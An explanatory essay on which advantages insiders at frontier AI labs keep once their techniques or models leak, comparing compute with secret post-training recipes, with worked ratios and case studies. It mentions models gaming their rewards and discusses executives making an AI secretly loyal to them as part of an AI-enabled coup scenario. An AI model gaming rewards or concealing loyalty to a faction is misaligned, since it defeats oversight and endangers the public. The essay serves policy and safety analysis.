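# Which insider AI advantages survive disclosure: post-training recipes and compute-bound capabilities

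## What insiders hold and what disclosure takes away

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Each of these "frontier labs" has unpublished training methods and unreleased models. Its executives and senior researchers can therefore use AI that customers, governments and competitors cannot, and a few of them have access that most of their colleagues lack. Such a group of insiders could try to use its access to gain power over a market, or even a state. Whether it could succeed for long depends a good deal on what happens once rivals learn the lab's secrets, which do get out when researchers change employers, companies publish results or hackers break in.

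Disclosure is any event through which rivals learn of a technique or capability, whether they learn only that it exists or obtain the model itself. A lasting edge is an advantage that survives disclosure long enough to help someone gain power. The two main candidates are secret techniques, above all the recipes for the later stages of training, and computing power, or "compute", which nobody acquires just by learning something. The way a lab makes a model helps explain why disclosure affects the two so differently.

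### From pretraining to inference

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, software sets the weights by running through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes the whole process in simplified form as building a large computer, pretraining a model on it, and then applying other techniques to draw out the pretrained model's latent abilities. OpenAI tracks pretraining with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text held back from its training, so lower is better. On the company's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first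 ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and under 0.8 for its most recent models.

Pretraining uses compute in one huge continuous job. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that GPT-4's run used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated for the magazine that OpenAI had some 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. He also estimated that a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, the size GPT-5 would have needed to keep up the earlier trend, would have taken at least 200,000 chips, and probably around half of the company's stock for three months.

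Post-training comes next, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab continues training on a much smaller set of worked examples so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing text. This uses little compute compared with pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the compute in this stage goes into generating the attempts. A training environment consists of the task, the software in which the model works on it, and the checker. A lab's post-training recipe is the set of methods, data and settings it uses across both stages.

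That recipe can matter a great deal. The AI commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows GPT-5.2 at nearly the same perplexity as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The comparison is a little shaky because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between the two models, which can shift the scores. But Pachocki himself concedes that written-out reasoning raises capability drastically and does not lower perplexity at all. The same graph also shows a large pretraining gain in 2026, so not all the valuable secrets are in post-training.

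Inference is the use of the finished model. Every answer takes some compute, a long chain of reasoning takes more, and the number of copies a lab can run at once depends on how many chips it can spare. One estimate that Transformer cites put 44% of OpenAI's compute into inference, which left only about half for training and experiments. So compute limits both what a lab can train and how much work it can get from the trained model.

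### What there is to hold

Know-how is the least tangible thing an insider group may have. It includes knowing which methods work, in what order and with what settings, and which plausible ideas the lab has already tried and dropped. People carry it in their heads and take it with them when they leave.

Code and training environments take real labour to produce, but they are files, so someone can copy them. An environment is only as good as its checker. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, so a checker that worked for last year's model may be useless for this year's.

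The weights are also a file, but anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without help from the people who trained it. OpenAI guards its weights for this reason. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, while developing GPT-6 Astra, the company strengthened the encryption of model weights, isolated its testing environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

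Authority over compute is the power to decide which jobs run on the lab's chips. No leak can transfer this power because it is not information, so a rival who read every planning document at OpenAI would have no more chips than before.

One person seldom has all of this. A researcher who designed a new recipe may need an executive's approval for a large run, and the executive may not know how to set it up.

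### Models that the public cannot use

It is well documented that AI labs hold strong models they have not released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that in summer 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and did not plan to release it for months. Every model behind the well-known chatbots, it adds, spends months inside its lab before release, partly for safety testing. Delaney and Acharya expect the commercial motive for withholding models to grow, because a lab with a good automated researcher has little reason to sell it to competitors, and they think some important systems may never be released. By April 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) described developers as increasingly using highly capable internal models to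 automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

A company can withhold a model from the public and still give some outsiders access. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* reported that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and, at the US government's request, offered it at first only to a small set of government-approved customers. Anthropic had also kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

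OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back part of what it can do. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. A company vice president said that it could discover and exploit new flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported on September 1 that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber features. Fortune (2026) lists the US government among those testers, along with companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to widen defensive use later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The restriction consists partly of training the model to refuse and partly of monitoring software. A lab can run its models without such protections, which gives people with that access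 a capability that paying customers of the same product lack. For example, OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of its testing procedure when its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July.

The gap seems to have widened since. In late September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). Two months later Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Her sources are anonymous and give no measurements. OpenAI's perplexity graph provides some independent support, since thezvi finds an internal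 model on it well ahead of the strongest numbered one.

One of Mills's examples is weaker than it sounds. She lists a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, among the feats of unreleased models. A mathematician at Anthropic produced it with what she calls a "research" version of Claude. But IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the announcement did not specify which version he had used. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also had not published a proof that a human could read, and independent checking had only begun.

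In all of these cases, a company kept something from the public. In none of them did a few people keep a model from the rest of their own lab. That would be much harder to hide, and outsiders would take longer to hear about it.

### Disclosure in steps

The smallest disclosure is that something is possible. OpenAI's olympiad result showed competitors that a language model could reach that level, but revealed very little about how. A rival can now spend money on a goal it knows is attainable, but it still lacks the method, code, data and weights. OpenAI's essay on perplexity is a purer example. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, and Pachocki admits that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Microsoft responded by scoring its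 own MAI-2 Base on the same test data, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A competitor could therefore see where it stood on OpenAI's curve, but could not learn from the curve how to improve. Pachocki attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without elaborating.

A description of the technique helps a rival more, because it lets the rival skip most of the search for the idea. The description may come from a paper, a new hire or a break-in. Delaney and Acharya recount that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. A rival with a description must still write the code, build the environments and find the settings by experiment, and descriptions tend to leave out the dull details on which success depends.

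Releasing the code and data removes most of that work. The rival can now rerun the recipe more or less as the leader ran it, though perhaps on different chips, and with staff who did not write the software and will struggle when it breaks. It still lacks the output of the run, which it can get only by using the compute needed to do the run itself.

Query access means that the rival can send the model questions and read the answers. It does not depend on any of the earlier disclosures. Every commercial release gives it to paying customers, and it can also be given away by accident. In July 2025, a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI. The rival can use the model's capability immediately and can collect answers as training data for its own model (distillation). But it does not get the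 weights or the method, and the owner can see its traffic, refuse some requests, and cut off its account.

A finished model is most fully disclosed when someone else obtains its weights. The owner can no longer switch anything off, and the new holder can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Delaney and Acharya give a financial motive for theft, which is that frontier training runs were approaching a billion dollars in 2025 and a thief avoids that cost. They add that a thief who wants to catch up with the leader has to steal the internal model, since a public one is months old. It is difficult for outsiders to judge how hard that would be. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, from defence against hobbyists to defence against the most capable attackers in the world, and Google described the security of its Gemini 2.5 as in line with level two.

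A rival that has a model's weights still lacks the chips to run it at scale. It also lacks the recipe for training the next model, because the weights contain no record of the data, environments and failed experiments behind the training.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Researchers compare a lead in technique with a lead in chips by expressing both in units of compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new technique is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) explains that with a gain of 2x, a developer reaches the same prediction error with half the compute. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab estimated such gains on a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found that three widely used improvements together gave about 3.5x. He also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's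 chief executive, as saying that frontier companies often find small gains of about 1.2x in the ordinary course of research, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x.

Effective compute is then physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the techniques used with it:

$$E = C \times g$$

where $C$ is physical compute and $g$ is the compute-equivalent gain over some common baseline. The leader's advantage over a rival is a ratio of two such products:

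$$\frac{E_L}{E_R} = \frac{C_L}{C_R} \times \frac{g_L}{g_R}$$

Full disclosure of the technique raises $g_R$ to equal $g_L$, so the second fraction becomes 1. It does nothing to the first.

If a leader has ten times a rival's compute and a technique that multiplies its lead by five, it is 50x ahead before disclosure and 10x ahead afterwards. Against a peer lab with about as much compute, the same technique gives the leader a 5x lead before disclosure and none afterwards.

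Partial leaks fall in between. A gain of 5x need not be one idea. On Amodei's figures it could be a single 2x improvement and five small ones of 1.2x, which multiply to almost exactly 5x if they don't interfere with one another. Suppose that only the 2x idea gets out:

| What the rival knows | Leader's lead over a rival with a tenth of its compute | Leader's lead over a peer lab |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50x | 5x |
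| The 2x idea only | 25x | 2.5x |
| The whole technique | 10x | 1x (no lead) |

The calculation treats $g$ as fixed, but the gain from scale-dependent techniques grows with compute. $g$ is also hard to measure for a post-training recipe, and Josephson's team looked only at pretraining. A recipe may also produce an ability that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute, in which case $g$ has no finite value. These problems matter little for the lead that remains after disclosure, because both sides then have the technique and the lead is the ratio of their compute.

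The letter $C$ stands for the compute that goes into a project, not all the compute the company owns. If an insider group at the leading lab could divert only a tenth of the lab's chips, it would have no more compute than the smaller rival in the example, and disclosure would eliminate its entire lead.

A rival with stolen weights skips the training run, so the leader loses its training advantage for that model. The leader can still run ten copies for every one the rival runs, and it still has ten times the compute for training a successor.

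A capability is compute-bound if a rival who knows the method still cannot reproduce or run it without a great deal of computing power. To continue the same example, suppose the smaller rival has 1 unit of compute, the leader has 10, and the 5x technique is secret. The rival's effective compute is 1 and the leader's is 50. Disclosure raises the rival's to 5. If an ability requires 4 units of effective compute, only secrecy kept the rival from it, and the ability stops being exclusive once the rival uses the technique. If an ability requires 30, the rival still cannot reach it, even with full knowledge of the method. A peer lab with 10 units would already have the first ability without the technique, and disclosure would raise its effective compute from 10 to 50, enough for the second as well.

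Insiders may not be able to tell beforehand which side of the line an ability will fall on. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but groundbreaking results began only with a model at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

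## Three answers to what gives a lasting edge

People who study competition between AI developers disagree about what would keep one developer ahead of its rivals. Some think only computing power lasts, because techniques spread. Others think a technique can be worth so much more than extra chips that whoever keeps it secret wins. Still others think the advantage doesn't have to last very long, because a developer that is far enough ahead for a few months can turn its lead into something more permanent.

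The best-known arguments for these answers come from writing about Chinese AI companies, espionage and coups. Each needs some adjusting before it applies to a few people inside one lab.

### Only compute lasts

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

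A lab in that position can try to get more out of each chip by inventing better techniques than the leaders have, replicating the leaders' techniques, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI judges each approach by whether it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. A technique that makes both labs twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap between them unchanged.

Small labs do invent new methods. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, created MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to process text, and GRPO, a more efficient method of reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips may even push a lab to try riskier ideas, since a leader that tries an untested design puts a far more expensive training run at risk. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments. The leaders can also pay more. Junior research scientists earn about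 \$350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against \$100,000 to \$200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI finds that the leaders' pay is still around twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power.

Some inventions also favour whoever has the most chips. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so if a small lab discovered something similar, its bigger competitors would benefit most once the idea became public. Smaller innovations don't favour large labs in this way, but they also offer less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the innovations it tested give small gains that do not grow with scale and that combine to less than 10x.

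Epoch AI adds that modern language models, scaling laws (the formulas that predict how a model improves with more compute) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute. These examples suggest a link, but they don't show that the ideas required large amounts of compute, because the list is short and those companies also employed a large share of the best researchers.

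Copying looks more promising. Researchers gossip, change jobs and work backwards from public hints, and sometimes just learning that something is possible prompts other labs to pursue it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI still doubts that copying closes a tenfold gap. Even a rival that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy other labs' results. The leaders also copy, by reading the academic literature, studying open models and hiring from smaller labs.

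As a rough guide to how much companies gain from each other's research in general, Epoch AI cites a study in which a 10% rise in R&D by firms working on similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a company's own market value. That falls far short of offsetting a tenfold difference in compute, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, so the figure adds little.

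Training on the leader's outputs passes the test best, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it cuts the compute a smaller lab needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. If the factor were four, a 10x compute gap would shrink to 2.5x. The leader can withhold this help by limiting its best model to internal use or a few chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

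Epoch AI concludes that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It thinks the capability gap could widen once AI speeds up AI research, because the leaders can run more copies of better models. Epoch isn't very confident about any of this, and says that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn the conclusion.

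The argument explains why a leader might stay ahead of MiniMax, but it is less encouraging for an insider group. A group inside OpenAI would also have to worry about Google and Anthropic, neither of which has a tenfold gap to make up.

A separate argument for compute is that the labs may not have many big secrets. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, try to estimate the value of inside knowledge. Buck Shlegeris, who drafted the post, would be indifferent between a job at a frontier lab, with all the private information that comes with it, and a crystal ball that showed him what he would otherwise learn about 2.5 months later. The median answer from the lab employees he asked was similar.

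Shlegeris doesn't think the leading labs have "that much secret sauce". His evidence is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If the leading labs had many powerful techniques that nobody else knew, the gap ought to be wider. But he adds that the developers of open models probably trained them partly on the outputs of closed ones, so their techniques may be further behind than their models are.

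A commenter on the post found the small gap puzzling because they had the impression that labs have kept many trade secrets from public research. The commenter suggested that copying from outputs might do more to narrow the gap than Shlegeris allows, that the open models might not be as good as they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. The commenter also thought that far more information flows between labs than to the public. If so, inside knowledge gives a lab even less of an edge over a peer lab than over an outsider like Shlegeris.

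There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on the 2.5-month figure, though. Shlegeris was asking about information that would help him make AI go well, and he ranks algorithms and architecture as the least important part of it. A trick that let a lab train the same model with half the compute might be useless to him but very valuable to a competitor. His figure also describes an ordinary technical employee. He estimates that such an employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive, so a group that included the chief executive would know more. He also wrote in May 2026, when he thought competition was forcing companies to release models quickly. He expected inside knowledge to become more valuable if one company pulled ahead and felt less pressure to release, and reports of powerful unreleased models later that year suggest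 that something like this may have begun.

### Secret techniques can decide

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for techniques in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He wrote that the breakthroughs American labs were then working on would, within a few years, matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster of chips. He supported US export controls on chips but thought that protecting techniques from China mattered far more. He argued that the controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs by perhaps 3x, while American labs were leaking techniques worth just as much.

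He reasoned partly from the ordinary rate of improvement in training efficiency, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over 3x. He counted further gains from methods that draw more out of a trained model. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. At that rate, a two-year lead in technique gives a 10x advantage in training efficiency, and a four-year lead gives 100x.

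Labs were running short of text to train on, and Aschenbrenner also argued that beyond this "data wall" even far more compute would not produce a better model. Labs would need a new method, probably involving reinforcement learning and training data that models generate for themselves. A rival without that method could not improve its models by buying more chips.

Earlier techniques had not opened up such gaps, he argued, because researchers had published nearly everything until a couple of years before he wrote. Any company that raised enough money could therefore build a fairly good model. The leading labs had since stopped publishing their advances, and he expected them to pull well ahead of everyone else.

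Aschenbrenner's alarm about leaks makes sense only if a technique loses its value once rivals have it. He claimed that a lab could keep the most valuable techniques from its rivals for long enough to win. He thought the labs' security was dreadful but fixable. Perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, and the lab could vet and monitor them. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. He thought keeping secrets from a determined state would be harder and would take the government's help.

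A later RAND report, which extends its work on securing model weights, makes containment sound harder than Aschenbrenner does. A lab can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its techniques are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. According to Mezha's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*, Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that there are "\$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and that people trying to steal them might be succeeding. His remark supports both sides, because a secret like that is valuable enough to matter a great deal and short enough for one person to memorize and take with them.

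Aschenbrenner also forecast that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, which means by mid-2026. Some of what he expected happened. The new method arrived, and it was reinforcement learning. OpenAI had an early version, known as Q*, by November 2023, and released o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although it calls its figure for o1 speculative.

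China got the breakthrough, but it may not have needed a leak. OpenAI sold o1 as a product, and anyone who tried it could see that the approach worked. Outsiders can't easily tell whether spies also took anything. If spies stole the technique, better security could protect the next one, but if competitors mostly worked it out after seeing the product, OpenAI would have had to hide the product too and give up the revenue.

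The wide divergence between labs has not clearly appeared either. In April 2026 Epoch AI said that open models trailed the frontier by a fairly constant lag, and it guessed that the gap between Chinese and American models hadn't changed much, though Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, thought it might be widening. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap stayed small because the secrets got out. A small gap therefore doesn't show that secrets are worth little, because the gap would also be small if they were worth a great deal and nobody managed to keep them.

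A better argument that techniques give a lasting edge today would rely more on rare jumps than on steady progress. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, would have needed to match o1. On three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models gave a compute-equivalent gain on the order of 10x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of the usual rate of progress. In one, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, and the others put the efficiency gain at about 3x or 4x a year. At those rates, a 10x jump equals 20 to 27 months of normal progress, while OpenAI kept its version of the technique secret for ten months.

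Most inside knowledge is much less valuable. If a lab employee's technical knowledge were 2.5 months ahead of the public's, then at 3x a year it would be worth about 1.26x in compute, which a competitor could match by buying a quarter more chips. Someone who knows the next idea as big as reasoning models has a far larger advantage, at least until others find it.

The 10x figure comes from problems with definite answers, where working step by step helps most, so the gain on other work may be smaller. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which offsets some of the saving.

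Another reason Epoch AI gives for not expecting too much from breakthroughs is that this one came from OpenAI, which already had plenty of chips. That is a good argument against a small company hoping to out-invent the leaders, but it doesn't apply to an insider group, which already works at such a lab and may be among the first to hear about the next breakthrough.

### A short lead is enough

A group that wants power may care less about having the best model than about having one particular ability before anyone else, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. Rivals can reach a fixed level of ability even if they never overtake the leader, and they may do so quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines estimates of models' training compute with their scores on a general capability index, and suggests that the compute needed to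 reach a given score falls about 60x a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about seven months. At the more usual estimate of 3x a year, it would take a little over two years.

The 60x figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels of capability, and it can't separate better techniques from training on other models' outputs. But if it is roughly right, a large lead in compute keeps a particular ability exclusive for months rather than decades. The value of that lead then depends on what someone could do in those months.

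Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use such a period to take over a country. The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, able to outperform top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. If everyone had such systems, people could keep each other in check, so the danger comes from only a few people having them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to narrow to fewer AI projects, and to fewer people within each project.

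Fewer projects are likely to stay at the frontier as costs rise. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first lab to automate AI research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge several labs into one national project to improve security or pool their chips. A project with a large enough lead could prolong it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors, or sabotaging them. It would probably not sell its most dangerous capabilities to the public, and would release the others only after a delay. A delay of a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability once AI was speeding up AI research.

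Many employees inside a project can currently use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions. Forethought expects labs to limit this access as models become more dangerous. The limits may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability. A head of state could demand the same, citing national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either of them. Senior people also influence how a lab allocates compute, and could direct more of it to their own projects. Once AI can do the research, the lab could replace the human researchers who now need access to its best models, which might leave only a few executives with access.

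The group might also be able to hide how capable its models were. When Forethought published the report, companies had no duty to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. As Buck and Anders mention, a California law, SB-53, now makes companies report on the risks of such models every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These reports might alert a government, but they don't give rivals the model, and they can be only as good as the information their writers receive.

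Davidson's account of how coups work, in the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, helps show why a brief advantage might be enough. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for instance by seizing radio stations and important buildings and announcing that the generals support them. If nobody resists, the claim becomes true. A tenth of an army can be enough if the rest are unsure what everyone else will do. The plotters need their advantage only until then, so a rival lab that matches their AI a year later will be dealing with people who already control the state.

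Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that other people would use their own AI to stop the plotters. Davidson replied that their AI would not be as good, and that even if it were, they might have nowhere to use it. If a president had deployed military robots that obeyed only him, an opponent with an equally clever AI could get excellent advice from it but could not install it on the robots.

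This answer depends less on having the best AI and more on having loyal AI in the right places, as Davidson admits. When Filan asked whether exclusive access alone would be enough for a head of state, Davidson said it was "a lot less clear". The head of state would most obviously use that access to get strategic and technical advice on placing loyal systems throughout the government and armed forces. Without those systems, the plotters would need something closer to science fiction, such as automated factories that quickly built a private army of advanced drones.

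Filan also asked why arms manufacturers don't use their own weapons to seize power. Davidson thinks they don't because they would need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and because many competing suppliers would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If only one to three companies had the most powerful AI, and that AI designed all the weapons, only a few suppliers would need to collude.

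A company's executives would still have a harder job than a president. They have exclusive access to their AI without having to ask for it, but they have no authority over the army, so they would have to make the AI secretly loyal to them. Davidson pointed out that a new test might expose this secret loyalty years later if someone had kept a copy of the model. Armed forces also use hundreds of different systems and look out for infiltration, so an AI company might not manage to build hidden control into all of them. Filan suggested that executives who knew their AI could conceal its loyalties might also be deterred by the worry that it was deceiving them. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could run tests that it had never taught the AI to pass, but he agreed that fear of a disloyal AI would make some plotters hesitate.

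Davidson's replies show that a short lead could be enough for a coup, but not that it probably would be. His concession about exclusive access is a particular problem for an insider group, because that is the advantage it has. Getting loyal systems into an army or a government requires procurement, testing and installation, which could easily take longer than a few months. The group would have to finish this before its rivals caught up or somebody noticed.

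The short-lead argument is about how long an advantage has to last, so it is compatible with either of the other answers, which are about where the advantage comes from. A group might get its few months from a secret technique or from control of an unusually large number of chips, or it might use one to get the other. A lab that spent the profits from a secret technique on chips would still have the chips after the secret came out. Forethought's recommendations cover both sources and include giving several independent groups access to the best AI. But Forethought warns that sharing the model may not be enough if a few people still have most of the compute needed to use it fully.

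### Where the answers disagree

The table shows what each answer implies about how AI labs work, on each of the six main factual questions.

| Question | Only compute lasts | Secret techniques can decide | A short lead is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast do techniques spread? | Within months, even if labs try to stop them | Slowly enough to matter, at least for the biggest ones | Possibly fast, but not before the group acts |
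| What does a recipe cost to use once rivals know it? | Too much for small rivals to use it fully | Little enough that a leak would be a disaster | Enough time, if not money, to delay rivals |
| How much does a compute gap matter between labs with the same techniques? | A great deal | Less than having a major technique that the other lab lacks | Enough to help the leader prolong its lead |
| Can rivals copy a model from its outputs? | In part, but not well enough to close a tenfold gap | They can copy abilities, but not the method for the next model | Not while the group withholds the model |
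| Can a small group command enough compute inside a lab? | It must, or it has no lasting edge | It needs less, while the secret holds | Yes, for long enough |
| Can a short lead become permanent? | Only if it becomes a lead in compute | Only with a steady supply of new secrets | Yes, through chips, lobbying, sabotage or a seizure of power |

Telling these two answers apart requires knowing how long it takes to turn a lead into power, as well as how fast rivals copy. If rivals usually catch up within six months, it would be unwise to rely on a secret lasting several years, but a group that needed only three months would be unaffected. Slow copying would support both answers, because it would make secrets more valuable and also give a group with a short lead more time to use it.

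A small group's edge depends heavily on how much of its lab's compute it controls. Suppose a lab and its closest rival each have 10 units of compute, and an insider group can use 1 of its lab's units. A secret technique that multiplies effective compute by 10 gives the group as much effective compute as the entire rival lab. If the secret gets out, the rival's effective compute rises to 100 while the group's stays at 10, and the group would need all of its own lab's compute to match the rival.

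Several of the questions are also hard to answer because comparisons between labs mostly use models that the public can test. If the leading labs withhold their best models, the gap between public models will be smaller than the real one, and anyone who uses it to judge the value of secrets will underestimate that value.

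## How quickly rivals reproduce a technique or match a withheld model

A rival copying another lab's technique has to learn that the method works, get it working with its own code and data, and complete a training run that uses it. A product launch can show within hours that a method works. Reproducing it may take weeks or years, depending on how much detail is known outside the original lab. The length of the training run depends on the rival's chips, however much the rival knows about the method. Epoch AI assumes the run takes three months, a round figure for a lab with enough chips.

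Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors in 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000. If 200,000 chips could train the model in three months, 16,000 would take more than three years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. DeepSeek would probably train a smaller model instead, but either way, a complete description of the leading lab's method would shorten its wait only slightly. Peer labs have the chips, so a group inside OpenAI or Anthropic has to worry much more about how soon its closest rivals learn of a method and get it working.

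### Copying o1 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI released the first version of o1 on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, the following January. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well on an index of general capability to the day the open model's weights became public. R1's lag is 130 days, counted from o1's release. That period covers everything DeepSeek had to do after seeing o1, though it may already have been working on reasoning before then.

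The tenfold difference in training compute comes from Epoch AI's estimates of about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations for R1 and a speculative $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in post-training, so it mostly reflects GPT-4o's training compute and gives little idea of how much OpenAI used to make reasoning work. The comparison still shows that DeepSeek could use the idea without matching OpenAI's training compute.

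A peer lab may have been much quicker. The Epoch AI essay repeats, as believable, a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic may have had a head start from its own research. But if the claim is true, a good peer lab got the method working in about two weeks, and most of the months before competing products appeared went to training, testing and deciding what to release.

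AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took outsiders longer. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months with a system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew in outline that AlphaFold 2 went straight from sets of related protein sequences to a predicted structure, used attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer relates parts of its input to each other), and had a component that gave consistent results however the protein was rotated. The team did not know the exact architecture, the formulas that scored errors during training, or DeepMind's other training innovations.

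RoseTTAFold's training run took four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, so most of the seven months presumably went on getting the method to work. The run used about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly half as many as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold was also less accurate, averaging about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a graph. DeepMind published its full method on July 15, 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out, so nobody can tell how long rivals would have taken to close the gap on their own.

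In both cases the leader had publicly shown that the capability was possible. An insider group that used a new technique only internally would deny rivals even that knowledge, but they could still have the same idea or reach the same capability another way.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its rivals

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but restricted access to it, saying the model was too powerful for general release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker starts without a password and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to take over the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours.

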